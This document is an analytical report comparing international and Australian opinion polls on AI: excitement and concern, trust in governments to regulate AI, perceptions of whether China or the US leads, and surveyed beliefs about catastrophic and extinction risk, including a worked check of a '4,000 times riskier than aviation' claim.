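People in hopeful countries can still be nervous about AI. In Singapore, 56% were nervous, the same as in Sweden and among the highest figures in the table outside the English-speaking group. Singaporeans were less excited and more nervous than Malaysians, Thais or Indonesians. The differences from Malaysia are small enough to be noise, but the 12-point gap in excitement with Thailand and Indonesia probably is not. Income may therefore still affect attitudes within Southeast Asia, in addition to something the region shares, perhaps trust in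 government, recent experience of fast growth or the way local media cover technology.

### Why the two polls disagree

Three things could explain why the AI Monitor's results differ from the World Risk Poll's: ChatGPT may have changed people's minds between the two surveys, the two organisations may have asked about different things, or they may have reached different people.

Timing is the easiest explanation to rule out. ChatGPT may have made people everywhere more nervous, but the income pattern was already there a year before its release. Ipsos did the fieldwork for its first wave in late 2021, the same year as the second World Risk Poll. In that wave, 78% of Chinese and 76% of Saudi respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 31% in France and 32% in Canada.

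The wording matters more, because Gallup asked about harm to people in the country, while Ipsos asks about products and services, which bring to mind things people choose to use. People can like the products and still expect trouble from the technology, as another Ipsos poll suggests. World Economic Forum (2023) reported that, among 24,471 adults in 34 countries, an average of 27% thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world in 2023. The figure was well above average in India, Indonesia and China, where most people were excited about AI products a year later.

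That result is a reason for caution about reading Asian excitement as a belief that AI is safe. People who call most predictions likely may have inflated it, and "problems" could mean anything from a crashed website to a war. But wording cannot fully explain the hopeful answers from poorer countries. The Ipsos statement about benefits and drawbacks is fairly close to Gallup's choice between help and harm, and people in poorer countries still answered it more hopefully than people in rich ones. In 2024, 62% of Indian respondents agreed with the Ipsos statement. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, only 31% of people in South Asia, most of whom live in India, expected AI mostly to help.

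One difference between the polls is which countries they cover. The most fearful countries in the World Risk Poll were Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda, and Ipsos surveyed none of them in 2024. South Africa was the only African country it surveyed, and nearly all its "emerging" countries were middle-income ones such as Mexico, Malaysia and Turkey. The AI Monitor's results therefore cannot contradict what Gallup found in East Africa.

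Within each country, Ipsos also reaches only people who are online. In the World Risk Poll, the worldwide net score was 22 points higher among people with internet access than among those without. If that gap held in East Africa, where about a fifth of people used the internet in 2019, leaving out everyone offline would raise the region's net score by about 17 points, from −29 to −12. An online poll of East Africa would have found much less pessimism than Gallup's did, but the net score would probably still have been negative.

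Ipsos's respondents differ from their compatriots in other ways besides being online. Across the first wave, 62% of business decision-makers trusted AI companies as much as other companies, compared with 45% of people without a job, so a sample with too many well-off professionals will look too trusting. But that gap is 17 points, while the gap between India (68%) and Canada (34%) on the same question was 34. Even if the Indian sample had consisted entirely of business decision-makers and the Canadian one of people without jobs, occupation would explain only about half of the gap between the countries, unless it matters far more in India than elsewhere.

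Argentina is the only Latin American country where Ipsos considered its first sample representative. In 2024, 52% of Argentines were excited, compared with an average of 60% in the other five countries of the region. This gap is what one would expect if connected samples exaggerate hope, but it is weak evidence because Chile, whose sample was more connected than its population, was even lower at 46%.

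The best evidence would come from asking a probability sample in a poor country both the Gallup question and the Ipsos ones. More recent African surveys fall short of that. The most positive results come from the Future Investment Initiative Institute, a foundation based in Saudi Arabia, which surveyed 61,316 people in 32 countries in August and September 2025. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 92% of Nigerians and Ghanaians said AI matters in daily life. This figure does not contradict the East African fears of 2021, because people can consider a technology important and still expect it to harm their country.

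Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys public opinion across Africa, has described the people an online poll there can reach. Its *Africans are increasingly online* (2026), a telephone survey of seven countries, found that 84% of adults who use the internet did so at least a few times a week, mostly on phones, and 82% got news from social media that often. Young adults were only slightly more regular users than their elders (87% against 74% to 83%). Differences in how often younger and older respondents go online should therefore not badly skew an online poll of Africans. Leaving out people who are not online at all distorts the results more.

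Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 25-country survey that also included sub-Saharan Africa, found that more people were concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Ipsos found the two feelings almost equally common in the same year. But Pew asked people which feeling was stronger, while Ipsos let them agree with both, so the difference in results reflects the questions as well as people's views.

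## Pew and Public First: how people rate their own country's power over AI

How much people fear AI probably depends on whether they think anyone can control it. People in a country without a frontier developer might think their own government can, or a foreign one, or nobody. In spring 2025 Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. A year later Public First, a London consultancy, published a poll asking people in 15 countries whether the United States or China was ahead in AI. The country people think is leading is often not the one they trust, and many people trust their own government even though no frontier developer has its headquarters in their country.

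### Whom Pew interviewed, and what they had heard

Pew Research Center surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. The average was about 1,180 per country, so each country's figures have a margin of error of at least 3 points. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries and met them in person in Israel and all nine middle-income countries. Australians and Americans answered through randomly recruited panels. In the United States, 3,605 people answered questions about trust in March, and 5,023 answered questions about their feelings about AI in June. The centre's main funder is a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts.

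Interviewers described AI as technology "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. Across countries, a median of 34% said "a lot", 47% said "a little" and 14% said "nothing at all". The share who had heard a lot correlated strongly with GDP per person (0.81). In Kenya 49% had heard nothing, as had 43% in Indonesia. South Korea was an exception among rich countries. Only 21% of Koreans said they had heard a lot, a smaller share than in Greece or Spain, though several Korean companies train their own models. Koreans may need to have heard more about AI before they call it "a lot".

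Pew also asked how people felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), followed by Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%), and lowest in South Korea (16%).

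Ipsos found that people in poorer countries are more excited about AI, but this divide almost disappears in Pew's figures. The median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% among the 16 high-income countries and 31% among the nine middle-income ones. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. Ipsos's online sample and agree-or-disagree questions probably account for some of the excitement it found, since Pew also interviewed people who are offline and did not use that question format. They may not account for all of it, because Pew did not survey China, Thailand or Malaysia, which were among the more excited countries in the Ipsos survey.

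Concern has since grown in some rich countries. According to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), the share of people who are mainly concerned about AI rose within a year by 9 points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia. The Australian rise is small enough to treat with caution. The fieldwork ended in June 2026, before that summer's AI incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused these increases.

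### Four questions about trust

Pew Research Center asked people how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "no trust at all" or "not sure", and Pew counted the first two as trust. Median trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Distrust was lowest for people's own country, at 32%, and highest for China, at 60%.

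The table shows twelve of the 25 countries, in order of trust in their own country.

| Country, 2025 | Heard a lot about AI (%) | More concerned than excited (%) | Trust own country (%) | Trust EU (%) | Trust US (%) | Trust China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14 | 19 | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 32 | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Germany | 51 | 29 | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Australia | 44 | 49 | 65 | 59 | 30 | 15 |
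| Canada | 41 | 45 | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| South Korea | 21 | 16 | 55 | 53 | 58 | 21 |
| Sweden | 46 | 31 | 55 | 54 | 25 | 15 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 24 | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 47 | 50 | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 53 | 28 | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Brazil | 22 | 48 | 36 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| Greece | 34 | 47 | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

Nigerians trusted all three foreign powers far more than their own country. Greeks did too, though their trust was much lower overall. In five of the nine EU members surveyed, trust in the EU was within a point of trust in the respondent's own country. This may be because EU law on AI applies in every member state, so people see a single system. But Britons, who have left the EU, also gave nearly equal answers (57% for Britain and 56% for the EU), so many people may simply trust or distrust public authorities in general.

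Trust in China to regulate AI was much higher when Pew put the same questions to 13,696 adults in 12 other countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) reports medians of 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China's figure can't be read as a rise from the 2025 median of 27%, because no country was in both sets and the newer set is mostly middle-income. In 2025, median trust in China was already 39% in the nine middle-income countries, compared with about 22% in the sixteen richer ones. The 35% for the United States is harder to explain, because its 2025 median in those nine middle-income countries was 50%. The choice of countries could be the reason for this too, but trust in the United States may really have fallen.

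### A view of AI or of the government?

India's 89% is hard to read as a judgement of how well India regulates AI. Only 46% of Indians said they had heard or read anything about AI, so at least 43 of those 89 points came from people who had heard nothing or did not say. Yet 71% of Indians said they trusted their country "a lot" to regulate it. Many of these people were presumably expressing confidence in their government or their country, and some may have been reluctant to criticise either in a face-to-face interview.

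The results by party point the same way. Pew Research Center found that in most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, which had a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Few voters in early 2025 are likely to have known how the parties' AI policies differed, though those who did could have trusted their own side for that reason.

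Trust in a foreign power to regulate AI is linked even more strongly to people's general opinion of that country. Among Turks with a favourable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left. Discussing the newer survey, Pew researcher Moira Fagan told Euronews Next that favourable views of China in middle-income countries probably contribute to the high trust in China on AI, IOL's *IA vai roubar empregos?* reports.

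In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their own country to regulate it more than people who were mainly concerned did. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned trusted their country. In Australia the figures were 81% and 55%. Perhaps people who expect good regulation have less to fear, or enthusiasts think AI is easy to regulate. But excited people also trusted foreign governments more. In Mexico, 56% of them trusted China, compared with 32% of the mainly concerned, though they have no obvious reason to know more good things about Chinese regulators. General trustfulness would explain trust in both their own and foreign governments. Age might too, because younger people tend to be more excited about AI and more trusting of China.

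The same link appears between countries, though less consistently. Across all 25, the correlation between the share who were mainly concerned and the share who trusted their own country was about −0.5, or −0.4 without India. Australia and Canada are the clearest exceptions, with high concern and high trust. People there seem to find AI worrying but think their own governments are fairly competent.

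The question seems to measure views of government more than views of AI. A better test would also ask respondents how much they trust their government to regulate something familiar, such as medicines. If someone trusted it to regulate medicines but not AI, their answers would reveal something about their view of AI.

### AI as a ranked concern

*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published by the news outlet Politico on 15 June 2026, reported the Public First poll. Public First surveyed over 18,000 people, or about 1,200 per country if the sample was divided evenly. The firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that the AI company Anthropic backs.

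Unlike Pew's questions, one of Public First's listed AI alongside other worries to gauge how much it concerned people. *AI becomes a top global concern*, by Zhang and Johnson, reports that just over a third of respondents put the development of AI among their main worries for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI, and many respondents described AI "taking control".

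In Public First's early 2023 poll in Britain and the United States, AI ranked below dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. It has probably moved up since then, but comparing the two rankings can't confirm this, because the countries and the competing worries were different. Question order also matters. If people had already answered a string of questions about AI, it would have been fresh in their minds when they reached the list.

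Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, while Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. Dahlkamp reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to make society better fell from 39% in 2024 to 31% in 2026, while the share who expected it to make society worse rose from 34% to 40%.

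Brazil shows how much such rankings can depend on the poll. It was the fourth most hopeful of the 15 countries in Public First's poll and the fourth most concerned of the 25 in Pew's 2025 survey. Opinion could have changed in the year between them, and the questions differed, since Public First asked about AI's effects on society and Pew asked about feelings towards AI in daily life. The samples may also have differed. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, 60% of Brazilians aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35, so a poll that reached too few older people would make Brazil look more hopeful than it is.

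### Who people think is ahead

In 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States itself, Japan, India and Vietnam. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* that a "clear majority" in the 11 countries saw China as the leader, but in several of them China was the most common answer and fell short of a majority. Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, reports that 40% or more chose China in Canada, Britain and France. A Russian-language article from takoekino.pro, *Китай обходит США в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), gives fuller figures, though at second hand. 40% of people in both Canada and France chose China and 27% chose the United States. The split was 44% to 26% in Britain and 49% to 36% in Mexico.

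American models lead the Artificial Analysis ranking, so the public in these countries appears to have the order wrong. The mistake is understandable, because the best American and Chinese models were only a few percentage points apart on hard tests, according to Stanford's AI Index, which Constantin cites. People may also have been judging something broader than the best model. Dahlkamp says the result shows which country people see as the dominant "AI superpower", while Chen refers to "capability and innovation". Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download might count for more if people were judging "capability and innovation" than if they were picking the dominant superpower.

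The American answers show how unstable this judgement is. In Public First's poll, 51% of Americans said the United States was ahead and 24% said China was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026, and only 12% said the United States was more advanced in developing AI, while 36% said China was. A further 18% called the two about equal and 33% were not sure.

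The "equal" option explains only part of the reversal. Suppose everyone who chose it had picked the United States instead. Suppose also that Pew's undecided share fell by 8 points, to match the 25% who named neither country in Public First's poll, and that those 8 points went to the United States too. The American share would still be 38%, 13 points below Public First's figure. Differences in wording or in the people surveyed must account for the rest. There is also reason for caution about a finding that "the world" thinks China is winning, because it comes from one poll and nobody has repeated the question in Canada or France with Pew's wording.

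### Canada: leading, regulating, harming

People can hold separate opinions about which country leads in AI, which can regulate it, and who will suffer if things go wrong. These opinions can diverge widely, as in Canada, which has no frontier developer of its own but borders the United States, home to the world's largest AI industry.

Canadians most often named China as the leader in AI, ahead of the United States. But only 17% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 33% who trusted the United States and 64% who trusted Canada, which is not competing for the lead.

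On the third, Canadians expected harm at home. In 2026, Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries how AI would affect jobs in their own country over the next 20 years. In 34 of them, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Canada was among the countries where people were especially likely to expect job losses, and about four in ten Canadians or more expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. Canadians evidently did not feel safe even though they trusted their own government. These figures come from three surveys over about 18 months, so they cannot show how many Canadians hold all three views.

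Expecting harm from AI also differs from being worried about it. South Koreans were among the most likely to predict job losses and greater inequality, with around seven in ten or more expecting fewer jobs, yet they were among the least likely to be mainly concerned about AI. Most (61%) were equally concerned and excited. The same distinction affects global summaries. Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. In Pew's survey of 37 countries that year, however, Israel was the only one where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

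### What a government without a frontier developer can regulate

Pew found that 64% of Canadians trust their government to regulate the *use* of AI. A government has real power over use whether or not its country has a frontier developer. It can tell hospitals, police forces, schools and employers what they may do with a model, fine companies that break its rules, or bar a product from sale. It has much less power over how a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou trains its next model, what tests the company runs first, or whether it stops when a test goes badly. Those decisions may matter most for advanced AI, because a sufficiently capable model could do damage across borders without anyone in Canada having chosen to use it.

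A Canadian could trust the Canadian government to regulate AI and still believe it could do nothing about a dangerous model abroad. Pew's question does not measure these beliefs separately, so high trust in one's own country is not evidence that people feel protected from catastrophic risk.

In their answers about foreign powers, people seem to have judged whether a government means well and shares their values more than whether it has the power to act. Canadians and Australians both rated Canada highest, then the EU, then the United States. This suggests that most were not thinking about leverage over developers, which should have produced the opposite order. The United States can pass laws that bind OpenAI and Anthropic directly, and companies would find the EU's much larger market harder to give up than Canada's. In countries like these, people put the least trust in the two governments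 that could do most about frontier developers.

Public First asked people how much they trusted AI models from different countries, and Chen reports the net scores (the share who trusted them minus the share who did not). Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16 and China tenth with −8. Japan has no frontier developer, and few respondents outside Japan can have used a Japanese model, so its score probably reflects the country's reputation. The most capable models come from the United States and China, so people in non-frontier countries who want to use them must depend on a country they may not trust.

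Hosting frontier developers does not seem to make people trust their country's regulation of AI either. Only 44% of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively, 11 points below the 25-country median, though the US government had more direct power over frontier developers than any other government in the survey.

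## Australia: catastrophe and extinction as the public sees them

In Pew's 2025 survey, Australians were among the most worried about AI, but about two-thirds trusted their own government to regulate it. Pew did not ask whether they feared a catastrophe. The University of Queensland and Ready Research, an Australian research group, have asked Australians about this twice, in the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA). The first survey, in early 2024, found that four in five Australians thought preventing an AI catastrophe should be a global priority, though it is less clear how many expect one.

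### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In the SARA survey of 1,141 adults in Australia, conducted between 18 January and 5 February 2024, 80% agreed when asked a question modelled on this statement.

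The respondents belonged to an online panel, and the researchers set quotas for age, gender and state. They then used multilevel regression with poststratification. This method uses a statistical model to estimate how people of each combination of sex, age, state and education would answer, then weights each estimate by the number of such people in the census. Like other weighting, it can't correct for traits the census doesn't record, such as an interest in technology.

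People can agree with the statement for different reasons. Some may think extinction is likely, while others may think even a tiny chance deserves attention, or may like the idea of countries working together. Descriptions of the result became broader. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) described it as support for preventing "catastrophic risks", which include disasters far short of extinction. In a press release carried by Medianet (2024), campaigners for an Australian AI safety institute cited the 80% as agreement about "AI risk" in general.

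In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

### How likely people think extinction is

SARA also asked how likely AI and other dangers were to cause human extinction in the next 50 years. About one in three Australians thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to do so. AI ranked third, after nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic and an asteroid impact.

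People probably don't mean anything precise by "moderately likely". Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in twenty by feel, and a respondent who has no idea may choose a moderate-sounding answer. The ranking of dangers is more informative than the one-in-three figure, because a respondent who overstates every danger doesn't change their order.

The polling company Roy Morgan asked a plainer question in a text-message survey of 3,543 respondents on 2–4 October 2025. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% said AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", up from 20% in 2023, and 75% said it did not. The rise is unlikely to be chance if the 2023 sample was of similar size.

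If respondents had taken Roy Morgan's question literally, more of them should have answered yes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% believes there is a risk, even though they wouldn't call extinction moderately likely. Most people presumably took the question to mean a serious risk. The shorter period also lowers the figure, since someone who fears what AI might do in 2060 could truthfully answer no.

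Together the two surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of Australians take the possibility of extinction from AI seriously. Far more, 80%, want the world to work on preventing it, so many people evidently support prevention without expecting extinction.

In Roy Morgan's poll, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say that AI creates more problems than it solves (68%) but the least likely to see a risk of extinction (21%). People aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to see that risk (32%). Fear of extinction therefore can't be just a stronger form of older people's discomfort with new technology.

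### What worries people most

SARA's 2024 respondents rated their concern about 14 possible bad outcomes. They worried most about AI acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high. When they chose three priorities for the government from a list, "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first.

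These top-ranked items are broad. A faulty medical chatbot would count as unsafe and untrustworthy, and "dangerous" outcomes could include almost anything on the list. At least a quarter of respondents chose a separate option, preventing human extinction, but it ranked below requiring safety audits and making companies liable for harm.

Talbot Mills Research surveyed 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January 2026 for the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. It asked them to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, instead of choosing from a list, and then grouped the answers. Minderoo's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 22% named job losses, 15% misinformation, 15% threats to privacy and 11% crime. Loss of control, including fears of a takeover or a catastrophic error, came fifth with 10%.

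The same respondents then rated a list of 17 concerns, and 68% were very or moderately concerned that AI might become conscious and surpass people's ability to control it, though this concern still ranked near the bottom. So the share worried about losing control of AI was 10% when respondents had to think of the risk themselves and 68% when the survey listed it. The 10% figure is closer to a measure of how readily the worry comes to mind. It probably understates how many people have the worry, because each respondent named only the biggest risk.

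### What Australians want from government

In 2024, 86% of Australians wanted a new government body for AI, like the one that regulates medicines, and two-thirds supported a six-month pause in AI development. Eight or nine in ten, depending on the summary, wanted Australia to lead international work on governing AI, so they evidently thought a country could do this without having a frontier developer.

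Four in ten respondents supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it, so they were not hostile to AI as such. People can want a technology and also want strict rules for it, as most people do with medicines.

The second SARA survey covered 933 people. Its technical report is dated 26 November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The psychologist Michael Noetel (2026) reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. When asked what stops people using AI, 57% of respondents chose privacy and 32% chose distrust of the companies that make it.

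In the same survey, 83% thought regulation was already behind the technology. When respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Asked to choose between managing risks and driving innovation, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks first.

Minderoo's survey shows how much such results depend on having only two options. Given a choice of strict rules, minimal rules or a balanced approach, 53% of respondents chose balance and 36% chose strict rules. After the pollster asked those who chose balance which way they leaned, 69% of all respondents favoured strict rules and 22% minimal ones. The 69% is close to SARA's 72%, so both surveys found that Australians lean the same way. But about half of the 69% had first chosen the balanced approach.

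### Where "4,000 times" comes from

The most quoted result of SARA 2025 is that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel combines this with forecasts of catastrophe from outside the survey to argue that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public's standard. He compares this risk to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. The 4,000 figure is a calculation rather than a survey result.

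The standard is about 150 deaths a year in commercial aviation, or a 1-in-30-million chance of death per flight. Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day. Five Dreamliners carrying about 330 people each would hold that many, so the multiple is consistent with the comparison to crashing planes.

To get from a forecast to deaths per year, one needs the chance of a catastrophe, the number of people it would kill and the period over which to spread the deaths:

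expected deaths a year = chance of catastrophe × deaths if it happens ÷ years

Noetel's lowest forecast is a 2% chance by 2100, about 75 years away. His article doesn't say how many people a catastrophe would kill, but working backwards from 600,000 deaths a year gives a typical death toll of 2.25 billion (600,000 × 75 ÷ 0.02), more than a quarter of humanity.

Forecasters rarely predict such a number directly. A mixture of two outcomes produces it more naturally. Suppose the 2% consists of a 0.4% chance of extinction, which would kill 8 billion people, and a 1.6% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity:

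(0.004 × 8 billion + 0.016 × 0.8 billion) ÷ 75 ≈ 597,000 deaths a year

Dividing by 150 gives 3,980, almost exactly Noetel's multiple. He also quotes a multiple of 30,000 for AI experts, whose forecast is probably the 12% at the top of his range. If a quarter of that 12% is extinction, the same method gives about 28,000. Both splits between extinction and lesser catastrophe are close to forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is probably his source. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

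The calculation first assumes that the forecasts are roughly right. Nobody can check them against past cases, as one can with forecasts of air crashes, and the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. Surveys of AI researchers also have problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised a poll of 2,778 researchers, known for its estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction, as possibly biased towards alarm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. They judged harms over the next five years, so their ratings can't simply replace a forecast for 2100.

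AI would still come out as riskier than flying even if the forecasts were far too high, though. By this method, AI would be as safe as aviation only if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were 2% ÷ 4,000, or 1 in 200,000. If the forecasters exaggerated a hundredfold, AI would still be 40 times riskier than flying. The exact multiple depends heavily on the forecasts, but a reader has to be very confident that AI is safe to reject the comparison altogether.

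A second assumption is that the deaths can be spread evenly over the years. Noetel writes that Australians "currently" face this level of risk, but a forecast for the period to 2100 can't establish the current risk. If the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet, the risk may be much lower than average this year and much higher in a later year.

The calculation also assumes that the 94% were thinking of catastrophe. Some may have heard "AI systems" and "aviation safety", thought of a driverless car or a program that reads X-rays, and expected each product to work as reliably as an aeroplane. They were not necessarily setting a limit on the chance that AI kills billions, although it would be odd to demand more safety from an X-ray program than from a technology that might end civilisation.

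### Is alarm cheap?

Respondents can agree that catastrophe should be prevented without giving anything up. The statement has famous supporters, disagreeing with it can seem callous, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. The 2024 questions did little to address these problems because they rarely mentioned the possible downsides of caution.

SARA 2025 did ask about trade-offs. Eighty percent of those surveyed supported delaying the development of advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half of respondents would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel concludes that Australians are willing to wait for safer AI.

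These questions are better than simply asking people whether they agree, and respondents seem to have weighed what they would give up, since fewer supported the longer delay. But the delay question told them to assume the 5% risk, so someone who thinks the real danger is negligible could still support a delay in the imagined case. What they would give up was also hypothetical, and a ten-year wait for medicines that nobody has invented is easier to accept in a survey than a higher tax or the loss of a chatbot they use at work.

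The 1% question also weakens the aviation result. Nearly all respondents had asked for aviation-level safety, but only half firmly refused a 1% chance of catastrophe when the reward was large enough. By Noetel's method, that risk is about 2,000 times the aviation standard. Many people may be willing to relax the standard for a big enough benefit.

Australians' low awareness of AI policy is further evidence that they hold their opinions lightly. In Minderoo's survey, only 9% had heard of the government's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. AI ranked eighth of ten issues by personal importance, at 68%, compared with 87% for digital privacy.

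Roy Morgan's results are the best evidence that Australians do not agree with every alarming claim. Three-quarters said no when the company asked whether AI presented a risk of extinction. It also asked half of its sample whether AI creates more problems than it solves and the other half whether it solves more than it creates, so a habit of agreeing would largely cancel out. Even so, 65% thought AI creates more problems. That habit may well inflate the 80% and the 94%, but it can't account for this majority.

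### Do 64% or 46% think the risks outweigh the benefits?

The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, reports in *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) that 52% of Australians said in 2024 that the risks of AI to society outweighed the benefits, and 64% said so in March 2026. But in Minderoo's survey two months earlier, 46% said the risks outweighed the benefits.

Three other results help to explain the gap. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, 46% of Australians thought the risks of AI were greater than the benefits (KPMG, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and 30% thought the benefits were greater (Information Age, *Aussies more scared than excited about AI*, 2025). The third result comes from Roy Morgan's question about problems.

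| Poll | Risks or problems greater (%) | Benefits or solutions greater (%) | Neither (%) | Risks greater, among those who took a side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, 2024 | 52 | 45 | 3 | 54 |
| Melbourne/KPMG, 2025 | 46 | 30 | 24 | 61 |
| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| Minderoo, January 2026 | 46 | 33 | 21 | 58 |
| Lowy Institute, March 2026 | 64 | 34 | 2 | 65 |

In the recent polls where nearly everyone took a side, about 65% of respondents thought the risks or problems were greater. In the others, where more than a fifth took neither side, 46% thought so. Minderoo reported "unsure" as an answer, while Lowy's published results show only the two sides. Excluding respondents who took neither side narrows the gap between Lowy and Minderoo from 18 points to 7, so the answer options probably explain more than half of the gap.

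In Minderoo's survey, 21% of respondents were unsure. If the samples were otherwise alike, 18 of those 21 percentage points would have had to join the 46% on the risk side to close the rest of the gap. Some lean towards risk is plausible, because people who know little about AI may choose caution when pressed, but this split would be very lopsided.

The samples probably differ too. In recent years the Lowy Institute has surveyed a panel whose members were recruited at random, while Minderoo used an online survey with quotas. Online volunteers may use AI more than other Australians, and AI users are more hopeful about it. Among the 58% of Minderoo's respondents who used AI, 34% thought the risks greater, which implies about 63% among the rest. If the share of users in the sample was ten points too high, the figure for all Australians would be about 49%, only three points above Minderoo's result.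 Sampling therefore explains the smaller part of the gap between the surveys, unless the panel differs in other ways.

Lowy's question may slightly raise the level of concern people report, because it asks about risks "to society". Roy Morgan found that 65% thought AI created more problems overall and 61% thought it did so for them personally.

Lowy's 12-point rise is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the change would be only about 4.4 points even with 1,000 people in each poll. Roy Morgan found an 8-point rise between 2023 and 2025 on its own question. Minderoo's figure was 46% in both August 2025 and January 2026, but that is a short period and the rise may have come earlier. Charles Lyons-Jones, who runs the Lowy poll, says the trend was uniform across age, education and income groups. All of this fieldwork came before the AI incidents of July to September 2026.

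### Which sponsors campaign for regulation

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for the 2024 SARA survey. The fund makes grants within effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider extinction from AI one of the world's most pressing problems. The researchers, Noetel and colleagues, used their findings to campaign for a dedicated regulator, independent audits and a safety laboratory. Campaigners were already using the aviation comparison earlier in 2025, when Australians for AI Safety argued that strong regulation had helped airlines to flourish, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

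Minderoo's survey is part of its SafeAI campaign. Calabrese (2026), writing for the foundation in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, presented the results as evidence that clear rules are needed. The summary of the campaign's report claims that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but the report's own figure is 46%.

The Lowy Institute and Roy Morgan don't campaign for AI regulation, yet both found more people who emphasised AI's risks than Minderoo did. A sponsor's wish for regulation therefore doesn't explain why Australians seem wary. It may have more effect on which questions are asked, such as those that compare AI with aviation or offer a delay that cuts a 5% risk to 0.5%. Roy Morgan's 25% is the best figure on extinction from a pollster without a cause to promote.

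## Australia: AI as an attack on the country

Australians can see AI as a threat to their country without expecting it to end humanity. In a July 2025 survey by the Australian National University (ANU), 77% of respondents called AI attacks on Australian people or businesses a moderate or major threat. No other threat on the list of 15 scored higher. In an October 2025 poll, three-quarters of Australians said AI presented no risk of human extinction within two decades.

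### Three surveys and a list of threats

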